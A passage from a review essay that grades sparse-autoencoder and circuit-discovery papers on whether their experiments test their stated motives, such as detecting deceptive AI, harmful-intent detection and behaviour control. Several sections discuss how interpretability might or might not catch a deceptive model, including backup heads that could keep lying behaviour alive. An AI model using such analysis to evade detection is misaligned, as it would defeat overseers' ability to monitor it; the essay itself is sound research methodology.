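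Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, made the original labels under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then labelled the same claims independently using fixed instructions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), was 0.66 for the rung of the method and 0.56 for both the rung of the claim and the gap. The researchers had set 0.6 in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement on both rungs, but only agreement on the rung of the method reached it.

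Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found gaps in 41.9% when it worked from the fixed instructions, nearly 12 points below its rate in the original session. The interval of 44% to 63% accounts only for chance in which papers were included, so the full uncertainty is larger.

Much of the disagreement is about ordinary scientific phrases. For example, "the circuit" may mean only "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting a gap in 12 claims that had one only because of such conventions, the share of claims with a gap fell from 53.5% to 47%. They also coded "may encode" the same as "encodes". The codebook behind the 53.5% puts "encodes" on the top rung, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim on the bottom rung.

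They warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They think it reflects the lack of a shared vocabulary for causal claims. One of the papers they used to calibrate the labels was worded more strongly than its methods supported, yet several groups had independently replicated its findings.

The pilot study compared claims with methods but did not cover motives. A paper can do well on that comparison and badly on the comparison of its aim with its tests, or the reverse. For example, a paper written to help catch deceptive AI might claim only that removing a certain attention head lowers a small model's score on apostrophes. Its claim has no gap, but its match grade for deception is 1 at best. Another paper might use a probe to catch real cases of deception, compare the probe with a monitor that reads only text, and add that the model "encodes deceit".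 Its match grade is 3, but its claim has a gap of two rungs.

In a smaller audit of the evidence for causal claims, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu argue that researchers often report a metric such as faithfulness as if it proved that they had found the cause of a behaviour. A circuit can reproduce the full model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses. Lin and Liu judged that 5 of 10 papers treated a metric this way and another 3 discussed the metric's limits without fully separating what it measures from the causal claim. They selected the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so they rightly don't present the result as an estimate for the field.

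They also had two people code 30 papers, and report that none had a section devoted to its causal assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether the full paper had such a section. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed any assumptions at all in only 57% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26.

If a paper's stated motive is deception, a good faithfulness score on an unrelated task earns it a 1. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of explainability papers claim to test faithfulness, but that figure therefore can't be used as the share of papers that test their stated motive.

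### Explanations tested on people

When a paper's stated aim is to produce explanations that people can use, testing this directly requires human participants. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted how often this happens. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", then searched the results for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback". They read the papers that had such a phrase, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested a method on people.

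| Group of papers | Number | Share known to have tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| All explainable AI papers found | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Those with a phrase about human testing | 253 | 51% |
| Those that were also on topic | 237 | 54% |

The numerator is 128 in every row, so whether the result is "almost nobody" or "about half" depends on the denominator. The title is based on the top row. The 0.7% figure assumes that none of the 18,001 papers without a listed phrase included a human test, but Suh and colleagues did not read those papers to check. Their list also left out "user study", a very common name for such a test, so a paper that included one but used none of the listed phrases in its title or abstract counts as having no human test.

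Of the papers that mention human testing or feedback, 54% ran a test, which is surprisingly low. Applying that figure to the whole field would overstate how common such tests are, because it leaves out papers that never mention them. Some of the other 109 papers compared a method with labels that people had made earlier, or used data from people to train a model, without showing anyone the explanations.

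Suh and colleagues found human tests in 0.7% of papers, and argue that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. However, they also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which 20% had evaluated their method with users. The samples differ, but Nauta and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves, while Suh and colleagues relied mostly on a keyword search, so 20% is probably the better guide to papers at large conferences.

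Neither figure is strong evidence about research on sparse autoencoders or circuits, because many papers on these subjects use the term "mechanistic interpretability" and would not match the search. Some motives also don't require a test with human participants. Suh and colleagues accept that such a test is probably unnecessary for work that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries, and researchers can score a deception detector on known cases without recruiting anyone.

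When the motive involves people, having participants is not enough for a 3. Of the 128 papers with a human test, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used college students instead of the pilots, doctors or security experts who were supposed to benefit. These papers get a 2 because they test a simplified version of the stated problem. Many others only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. Those are closer to a 1, because a person can like an explanation without being able to use it.

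## Worked coding of sparse autoencoder papers

The October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues is the fullest account of how people use sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They searched Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and the ACL Anthology (an archive of language research), mostly for work from 2024 to 2026. They found 194 distinct records and kept 138 studies after checking scope and sources.

They gave each study a primary topic, as well as labels for what its authors do with features and what the work is for. A study can have several labels of each kind, so the numbers in this table add up to more than 138.

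| What the work is for | Describe features | Predict or diagnose | Trace a computation | Edit a model or build a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General methods and tools | 58 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Reasoning and adaptation | 15 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Regulating behaviour | 14 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Linguistic distinctions | 14 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 11 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Speech and images | 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
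| Text analysis | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |

In the largest group, 58 studies (42% of the total), the authors describe features without a particular application in mind. Most of them presumably want a better method or a better understanding of language models. The label for regulating behaviour, the closest to safety, applies to between 16 and 38 studies (12% to 28%), depending on how much the four groups in that row overlap. At most 14 studies trace how one part of a computation leads to another.

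The same features can serve opposite aims, so even these labels don't show why researchers did the work. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of features that mark a text's language. Kim and colleagues removed them so that a search system could match documents by meaning, while Gurgurov and colleagues strengthened them to control which language a chatbot answered in.

A coder has to read the papers to find the aim. Eight papers and one post from an AI company illustrate how the match grades work. They differ in their authors, venues and reasons, but they are not a random sample, so they don't show how common each grade is.

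### Deception as a distant goal

Cunningham and colleagues, who published their paper at ICLR in 2024, have many ties to AI safety. Their affiliations include MATS, Apollo Research and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, and one author had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and another from Open Philanthropy. The preprint lists Hoagy Cunningham first, with EleutherAI and MATS as affiliations. The ICLR listing puts Robert Huben first, who has no affiliation in the preprint. A coder who looked up only the first author's employer could therefore get a different answer for each version.

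"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" mentions deception in its introduction and again in its conclusion, which describes an "ambitious dream" called enumerative safety. This would mean listing all of a model's features, explaining its computations in terms of that list, and so guaranteeing that it will not do dangerous things such as deceive people. A direct test would take a model that deceives someone and check whether the list reveals the deception.

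Their main experiments are much simpler. They scored how well a language model could describe 150 features from each of several methods. They also tested edits to a model on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They changed a name in the sentence, saved the model's feature strengths, and copied these one by one into a run on the original sentence. With SAE features, the model's predictions moved towards those for the other name after fewer edits than with principal component analysis, an older way of splitting up activations.

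The paper gets a 1 for misalignment because its evidence is a proxy metric and a toy task. It gets a 2 for scientific understanding. It directly examines what real models represent, but doesn't compare this with what someone could learn from the models' inputs and outputs alone.

A smaller result from Cunningham and colleagues is more relevant to enumerative safety. When they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The dictionary had left out information the model uses, as they acknowledge, so it can't guarantee the absence of deception.

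Later work has also made the interpretability score less reassuring. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a 2026 comparison by Heap and colleagues found similar average scores, in several settings, for features from trained models and from models with random weights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a good average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything a model learned.

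A feature can also be easy to describe and still miss many of the cases its description covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the new passages activated it too. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer. People compared passages that had failed to activate a feature with ones that did activate it, and rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable.

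The 6% applies mostly to common, simple features, because the method excluded about four-fifths of the 10,000 features that Tian and colleagues sampled. A feature for deception might well be among the rarer ones. Anyone who wanted to use it to detect deception would need to know how often it fails to activate when deception occurs, and the interpretability score doesn't measure that.

### When the method is the whole reason

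*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, ICLR 2025) does not mention safety in its abstract or introduction. Gao and colleagues write that SAEs are "difficult to train" and that earlier ones were small, and they set out to make bigger ones work. The only motivation they give is improving the method, so the paper gets no match grade.

All nine authors list OpenAI as their affiliation, and a footnote credits the company's Superalignment Interpretability team. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team's name is evidence of affiliation, so it belongs in that column rather than being coded as a misalignment motive, even if it is a good guide to what the authors privately cared about.

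Their method, called TopK, drops the penalty on feature strengths. It keeps the k strongest features for each token (a word or word fragment) and sets the others to zero, so the researchers can choose exactly how many features are active. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity over 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its features were "dead", meaning they had stopped activating, compared with up to 90% in test runs without the team's fixes.

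Gao and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the choice of proxy metric. A common score compares the SAE's copy of a layer with setting the whole layer to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with layer zeroed − loss with copy) / (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2%, but the score uses a zeroed layer as its baseline, and zeroing a layer damages the model so badly that even a poor copy of the layer scores well. For example, if the original model had a hypothetical loss of 2 and zeroing the layer raised it to 10, a copy that gave a loss of 2.144 would score (10 − 2.144) / (10 − 2) = 98.2%. Gao and colleagues also measured the damage more informatively. With the copy in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a similar model trained with 10% of the computing power.

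Gao and colleagues write that the real purpose of SAEs is to find features that are useful for applications. In the limitations section of their 2024 preprint, they list steering, anomaly detection and finding circuits as applications that still need study. A coder who reads that far could record behaviour control as a secondary reason and give it a 0.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, an ICML paper, tested whether the usual proxies predict anything more useful. They complain that researchers judge SAEs by proxies with "unclear practical relevance" and propose eight measures instead, which they applied to over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Some of the measures are themselves proxies, while others involve a small practical task:

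- To test unlearning, they suppress features associated with biology text, then check whether the model does worse on questions about hazardous biology but not on other subjects.
- To test the removal of a misleading cue, they start with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting someone's profession. They delete about 20 features linked to gender and measure whether it gets better at predicting the profession.
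- To test whether features separate related facts, they try to make a model place Paris in Japan while still believing that Parisians speak French.

Designs that did well on the old proxies didn't reliably do well on these tests. The Matryoshka design was slightly worse than others at reconstructing activations with few features, but it did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. The paper also reports that methods without SAEs beat SAEs on several of the tasks, which were kept so that the benchmark would cover a range of uses.

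SAEBench's stated motivation is also a better way to build and judge SAEs, so it gets no grade either. Testing an unstated aim earns no credit, which is slightly unfair here because SAEBench's unlearning task bears on safety more than anything in Cunningham and colleagues' paper does.

SAEBench is hard to classify by affiliation. Its fifteen authors include people from Anthropic, MATS, Decode Research and University College London, so the paper counts as safety-affiliated if one author's employer is enough. It doesn't count under the lead-author rule, because the first author is independent and the last, Neel Nanda, lists no affiliation. David Chanin lists only University College London, though the paper on feature absorption also lists LASR Labs for him.

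Gao and colleagues found that larger SAEs generally score better on their measures, but Tian and colleagues found that features in wider SAEs respond less reliably to similar text, across seven designs. Making an SAE larger can apparently improve one kind of quality while worsening another.

SAEs may also fail to find the right features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from a known set of directions and checked how many of these each method recovered. With 3,072 true directions, the ones that TopK learned had an average similarity of 0.98 to the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 12,288 directions, the average fell to 0.18. This shows that the method can fail badly when there are many directions to recover, but not that the SAE for GPT-4 failed, because the data was artificial and there was far less of it than Gao and colleagues used.

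### Steering and detection against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is an ICML paper, written mostly by researchers in Stanford's computer science department. The abstract opens by calling fine-grained steering of a model's outputs "essential for safety and reliability". The introduction adds that prompting and fine-tuning, the usual ways to control a model, are vulnerable to jailbreaks and hard to interpret. The paper therefore gives two motivations, general safety and behaviour control.

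The researchers took 500 concepts at a time from published descriptions of SAE features. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they tried to make a model bring it into answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

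score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes the overall score 0. An answer that keeps mentioning the bridge but ignores the question therefore scores 0. Half of the instructions were used to choose each method's steering strength, and the other half were used to measure the result.

Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or at detecting whether a text contained a concept. One of the best detection methods was also one of the simplest. It uses the difference between the model's average activity on texts with the concept and its average activity on texts without it.

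The paper by Wu and colleagues scores 3 for behaviour control because it tested control of free-form answers and compared it with methods that use no interpretability. It scores 1 for general safety because its concepts come from a general list of features, and a technique that is good at making a model mention bridges may still be bad at preventing dangerous advice.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe their work as a partial rebuttal to AxBench. They used labelled data to choose and describe SAE features, and got close to the benchmark performance of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. AxBench's poor result for SAEs therefore seems to come partly from how it picked features. But using labelled data gives up some of the advantage of SAEs, which can find features without it. And since prompting had beaten fine-tuning on AxBench, getting close to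 LoRA doesn't make SAEs as good as the best baseline.

Steering sometimes works better than prompting. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test by Gurgurov and colleagues of ways to control which language a chatbot answers in. Averaged over 32 languages, steering with differences in average activity scored 84.5 out of 100, prompting in English scored 67.7, and the equivalent steering method with SAE features scored 42.3. The comparison isn't quite fair to SAEs, because they were available for only five of the model's layers and the two steering methods used different layers.

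The wording of a prompt can also make a baseline look weak. In another study from the survey, Li and colleagues strengthened features related to sentiment to help a model classify film reviews. This raised the model's score from 45.3 to 82.5 under one prompt and from 86.4 to 89.4 under another. Reporting only the first prompt would make the technique seem much more useful. A coder who records whether a paper has a baseline should also record how well it performs.

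Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues at MIT and Google DeepMind studied detection in their ICML paper *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They reasoned that an SAE's features can't be checked directly, because nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, but that if the features are real, they should help with practical tasks. They therefore trained probes under difficult conditions, such as having few examples or many wrong labels.

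SAE features sometimes outperformed ordinary activations on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one apparent success, in which probes that combined SAE features from a whole passage looked promising, but it shrank when the researchers let the ordinary probes combine information in a similar way.

The stated reason is to find out whether SAE features are real, which counts as scientific understanding, and the test scores a 2. Usefulness is only indirect evidence that features are real because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature can predict something well even if the model never uses it. A clear win for SAEs therefore wouldn't have settled the question.

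Google DeepMind's interpretability team came closer to testing a safety use in a March 2025 post, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team asked whether SAEs would help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. Such unfamiliar requests matter because people who misuse a model keep inventing new ways to ask.

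Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did fit them but was clearly worse on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap. These results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

The team chose the task because it resembled something a company would want to do, then used it to decide whether the method was worth pursuing. The post still gets only a 2 for general safety under the strict rule, because a linear probe also uses the model's internal activity and so doesn't count as a non-interpretability baseline.

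### Looking for something unknown

Steering and detection both start with a known target, such as a bridge or a harmful request. Researchers can collect examples of the target and train a simple probe on them, so an SAE adds little. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with simple methods in such cases. They think SAEs make more sense for exploring data when nobody knows what to look for.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (ICML 2025), by Movva, Peng and colleagues at universities, presents a method to help social scientists find patterns in large collections of text, such as what makes people click on a headline. The method trains an SAE on numerical summaries of the texts and picks the features that best predict clicks. A language model then describes each feature in plain words. One description, "mentions being surprised or shocked", becomes a testable hypothesis about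 headlines.

On real datasets, including headlines and US congressional speeches, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives. It also needed far less computing power than recent methods that have a language model propose hypotheses directly. The paper gets a 3 for scientific understanding because its stated aim is to learn about the world from text, and the researchers tested this on real questions against methods that don't use SAEs. The findings are correlations, so they don't show that adding surprise to a headline would bring in more readers.

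The paper would probably not be counted as alignment research, and rightly so. But its test is one of the closest matches to its aim among the papers coded here, and its result is one of the better ones for SAEs.

In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) also wanted to learn something new, this time about the language model itself. They note that language models can judge research papers to some extent, but that little is known about "the internal mechanisms that enable this capability". Three of the four authors work only at the Open University, and they presented the paper at a workshop on scholarly data.

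The researchers started with 38,639 computer science papers. For each citation or journal measure, they kept only the papers in the top and bottom quarters. A language model wrote a three-sentence summary of each paper, and the researchers averaged the SAE features that were active while it wrote. They then trained a decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict from these features whether a paper came from the top or bottom quarter.

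| What the classifier predicts | SAE features, three set-ups | BERT, a standard text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the paper | 65% to 72% | 65% |
| Journal's influence score | 73% to 76% | 81% |
| Journal's h-index | 71% to 75% | 83% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the features contain useful information. Features for literature reviews and for popular technologies such as cloud computing were among the most informative.

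In this experiment, the language model only summarised papers and was never asked to judge them. The decision tree then learned which of the model's features are associated with citations. The model may represent a paper as a literature review without representing it as good. McCoubrey and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but even a perfect measure wouldn't show that the model represents quality. To test the stated aim, the researchers could have asked the model to rate papers, then changed a feature and checked whether the ratings changed. The experiment gets a 1 for scientific understanding.

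A single sentence can also contain several reasons. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) study image models and write that understanding these models' internals is critical for "trust, controllability, and scientific analysis". They work at research institutes and universities in Germany and France and list no AI safety organisation among their affiliations.

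They took images that people had already labelled and looked for features that match the labels. An SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, so their method can match a label to a small group of features. They then made pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, for example a bird with a plain belly in one and a striped belly in the other. If the match is right, the features for "striped belly" should switch on when the stripes appear.

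Of the measures they evaluated, only their own reliably distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one. They also found that very large dictionaries matched the labels better but had features that responded less accurately to the edited pictures, and that medium-sized dictionaries offered the best compromise.

Of the three reasons, scientific understanding gets a 2 because the edited images test what the features represent, but the paper doesn't compare the results with what the image model's outputs alone would show. Explanation and trust gets a 1 because Klotz and colleagues use labels that people made earlier and deliberately avoid user studies, so nobody had to decide whether to trust a model. Controllability gets a 0 because the experiments change the images rather than control the model.

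### The grades side by side

| Work | Stated reason | Main test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Misalignment | Descriptions of features; completing a sentence with a name | 1 |
| | Scientific understanding | The same | 2 |
| Gao and colleagues | Method improvement only | Size, sparsity and quality of SAEs, up to 16 million features | None |
| *SAEBench* | Method improvement only | Eight measures on over 200 SAEs | None |
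| Wu and colleagues | Behaviour control | Steering towards concepts, against prompting and fine-tuning | 3 |
| | General safety | The same | 1 |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Probes with SAE features, against probes on ordinary activations | 2 |
| Google DeepMind's team | General safety | Detecting harmful requests, against probes on ordinary activations | 2 |
| Movva and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Finding patterns in real text, against methods without SAEs | 3 |
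| McCoubrey and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Predicting citations and journal rank from features | 1 |
| Klotz and colleagues | Scientific understanding | Matching features to labels and edited images | 2 |
| | Explanation and trust | The same | 1 |
| | Behaviour control | None | 0 |

Several of these entries could reasonably be coded differently. The choice matters most for AxBench, whose introduction starts by saying that language models must follow instructions and be "aligned to human goals and values". A coder who takes that as a reference to the alignment problem would record a misalignment motive, which could change the paper from "no" to "yes" in a count of such motives. General safety seems the better label, because the sentence gives alignment as a condition for models to be useful and the abstract mentions only safety and reliability. But AxBench does use "aligned" in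 roughly the sense that alignment researchers do.

Choi and colleagues want "reliable and reproducible analysis", by which they mean that two SAEs trained on the same data should find the same features. Coding this as general safety would misread "reliable", because the goal doesn't concern whether the language model is safe to use. Choosing between method improvement and scientific understanding is harder, because they also ask whether SAE features reflect the model or are artefacts of training.

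If the coder chooses understanding, the paper by Choi and colleagues scores 1. Their new method made features 17.6% more consistent between training runs than the average of six existing methods. Consistency is a proxy for finding the true directions, since two runs could agree on the same wrong features. They found that it correlated closely with finding the true directions in artificial data, which makes it a fairly good proxy, though nobody knows the true directions in a real model.

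Examples can also lead someone skimming for safety words to record a general safety motive that the paper's argument doesn't depend on. In their introduction, Tian and colleagues use a feature for "harmful requests" to explain why it matters whether a feature catches every relevant text. The example would work just as well with watermelons, which they use in their main diagram, and the rest of the argument is about how well researchers understand features. Applying the test of deleting the sentences that give a reason removes the safety motive but leaves the case for the paper intact.

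A second coder could argue that SAEBench's purpose is practical relevance and that unlearning and removing misleading cues are forms of behaviour control. The paper would then get a 2, because its tasks are simplified. The unlearning task follows earlier work by Farrell and colleagues, who first kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answers. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, that left 172 of 1,273 questions for the smaller of two models. Making a model fail a few multiple-choice questions is much easier than ensuring that it can't help anyone build a weapon.

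Coders who agree on all the motives could still disagree about baselines. If a linear probe counts as a simple alternative to interpretability, the score for DeepMind's harmful-intent test rises from 2 to 3. Coders could count the probe because an engineer choosing a detector would see it as the obvious simple option, or exclude it because, like an SAE, it needs access to the model's internals. It would be best to settle this rule before grading begins, because many SAE papers use linear probes as their main comparison.

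## Worked coding of circuit papers

Most circuit papers report a version of the same experiment. The first three steps here are the common workflow that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found in earlier circuit research and described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The fourth step is scoring the result.

1. Choose a narrow behaviour, write many prompts that produce it, and choose a number that measures it.
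2. Decide which parts of the model to treat as units, such as attention heads or single neurons, and map the connections between them.
3. Replace the activity of one unit or connection at a time with its activity on a different input, and keep the ones that change the output when replaced.
4. Run the circuit with everything outside it replaced, and compare its output with the full model's. This is the test of faithfulness.

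The best-known task, the one about Mary and John, is called indirect object identification because the missing name is the sentence's indirect object. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's raw score for "Mary" was on average 3.56 higher than its score for "John", which typically makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely. With only their 26-head circuit intact, the average difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's, which makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely.

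Many later papers use a ratio that also allows for how the model scores when every unit has been replaced:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything replaced) / (full model − everything replaced)

If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.4 and the fully replaced model 1, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

A good score doesn't prove that the circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46. They then removed the same heads from a circuit and from the full model, since a complete circuit should lose as much as the model does. The simpler circuit failed this test easily. The 26-head circuit usually passed, but a deliberate search found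 sets of heads whose removal made the two results differ by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original preference for "Mary".

### What the Mary-and-John task can show about deception

The result most relevant to oversight is a mistake that Wang and colleagues predicted from the circuit. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives away a bottle of milk. GPT-2 then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. An overseer would like to predict a model's failures this way, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

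The task is much easier to study than deception. The researchers knew the right answer for every sentence and could write a simple rule for finding it. Someone looking for deception may not know which of a model's statements are lies, let alone what rule produces them. The answer is also a single word, and the sentences came from 15 templates. Orgad and colleagues point out that many studies of language models' mechanisms examine only the next token, although models in real use write many tokens in a row.

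When Wang and colleagues switched off all of the main heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the model's preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. If a model had similar backups for lying, switching off the heads that produced the lies might not stop it from lying.

Success on this task therefore shows that researchers can trace a simple behaviour through a real language model, at least approximately. This is groundwork for studying deception, but it provides no evidence that the same method would find it. In their survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez and colleagues also say it is unclear whether current methods suit the crucial failures that tests of behaviour miss.

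Researchers keep using the task partly because it is convenient. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because GPT-2 gets some prompts right and others wrong, the answer is easy to score, and there are earlier results for comparison. But the task is now so familiar that it can be a poor test of AI systems that look for circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit and its main types of heads, apparently from memory. The response also credits the work to Anthropic, although most of the researchers were at Redwood Research.

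### Finding circuits automatically

Conmy and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. Their method, ACDC, automates the third step. It starts at the model's output and works backwards, replacing one connection at a time with its activity on an altered prompt. It removes the connection for good if

D(new circuit) − D(current circuit) < τ

where D measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. Suppose τ is 0.05. If removing a connection raises D from 0.10 to 0.12, the connection goes. If removing the next one would raise D from 0.12 to 0.30, it stays.

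One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be above 17. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The paper scores how well ACDC separates the connections in published circuits from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is about chance and 1 is perfect. ACDC scored 0.87 on the Mary-and-John task, ahead of two older methods at 0.82 and 0.79. But its score fell to 0.59 when it was set to preserve the gap between the two names instead of the model's full predictions. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits are an unreliable answer key, because people may have included unnecessary connections and missed important ones.

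The introduction gives scientific understanding as the reason for the work. It mentions the causes of new capabilities in language models and says that manual inspection is a major obstacle to studying larger ones. Safety comes up only in an impact statement in the appendix, which says that transparency plays an important role in "ensuring the safe development of AI systems". This wording supports only a general safety code, although the authors may well have had misalignment in mind, since the statement cites an overview of catastrophic AI risks. The statement also expresses hope that interpretability will help people find and fix model errors, and warns that its biggest effect could be more capable AI or misuse.

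The paper gets a 1 for scientific understanding because its main tests measure agreement with known circuits, which is a proxy for learning something new. An appendix has early evidence of a new finding about how GPT-2 predicts gendered pronouns, so a generous coder could give it a 2. The paper also gets a 1 for general safety, and a 0 for debugging because nobody fixed an error.

The ACDC paper has ties to AI safety. Its last author works at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, and it thanks Redwood Research for supporting the project through a programme called REMIX. The first author is listed as independent, so a rule based only on first authors would miss the connection.

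Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues worked on the same problem without such ties in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (NeurIPS 2024). All four authors were at Princeton, and their funding came from the US National Science Foundation, a Sloan fellowship and a university fellowship.

Instead of testing connections one by one, Edge Pruning gives each connection an adjustable weight z between 0 and 1. The model then receives a blend of the connection's normal activity and its activity on an altered prompt:

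blend = z × normal + (1 − z) × altered

Training adjusts all the weights together to keep the model's predictions the same while pushing as many weights as possible towards zero. At the end, each weight becomes 0 or 1, and the connections with weight 1 form the circuit. On a varied version of the Mary-and-John task, Edge Pruning found a circuit as faithful as ACDC's with 2.65 times fewer connections. ACDC needed over 11 hours for 400 examples, while Edge Pruning processed 100,000 in about 51 minutes and matched the full model's predictions more closely.

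The researchers then used the method on CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times as large as GPT-2 small. They gave it logic problems such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", either with instructions or with a few solved examples.

| Part of the model | Connections | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82% | 89% |
| Circuit found with instructions | 1,041 | 79% | 75% |
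| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 76% | 87% |
| Connections in both circuits | 653 | 73% | 68% |

The overlap suggests that the model solves the problems in much the same way under both kinds of prompt. This is a finding about a real model, so the paper gets a 2 for scientific understanding. A 3 would require a comparison with what someone could have learned from the model's answers alone. The paper reports that even these small circuits were hard to interpret in full, and warns that a perfectly faithful circuit can still misrepresent how the model works.

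As with ACDC, safety appears only in the impact statement, where one sentence calls understanding large models "crucial for their continued safe development and deployment". The paper gets a 1, since answering logic problems correctly is a toy test of safety.

Two later works are about the search methods themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is an ICML paper with 23 authors, mostly at universities. It is about how to tell whether new interpretability methods are real improvements. Its benchmark's four tasks are the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. None involves refusal, deception or any other safety behaviour.

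MIB measures faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them. One of its scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best methods scored 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task but 0.18 on the harder science questions, where random circuits scored 0.74. Methods can therefore look nearly perfect on the field's most popular task and still do worse on a more realistic one. Mueller and colleagues chose two little-studied tasks partly because they worried about methods becoming tuned to familiar ones.

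MIB's abstract and introduction give only method improvement as a reason, so the paper gets no grade. The benchmark has helped improve methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on it, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for finding circuits.

*MechRL* (2026) aims to avoid starting a new search for every behaviour. It trains an agent to remove connections and rewards it for keeping the circuit faithful. After training on twelve behaviours, the same agent could find circuits for behaviours it had not seen. The introduction describes mechanistic interpretability as an effort to explain models, but it justifies this project on the grounds that existing searches can't reuse what they have learned. This motive is method improvement only, so the paper gets no grade either.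 A coder who treated the description of the field as a motive would also code the paper as scientific understanding, and by that standard almost no circuit paper would be coded as method improvement alone.

### Tracing facts and failed edits

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also a NeurIPS paper, studies facts that a model has stored. To complete "The official language of France is", the model has to supply "French" itself, whereas in the Mary-and-John task the answer is already in the sentence.

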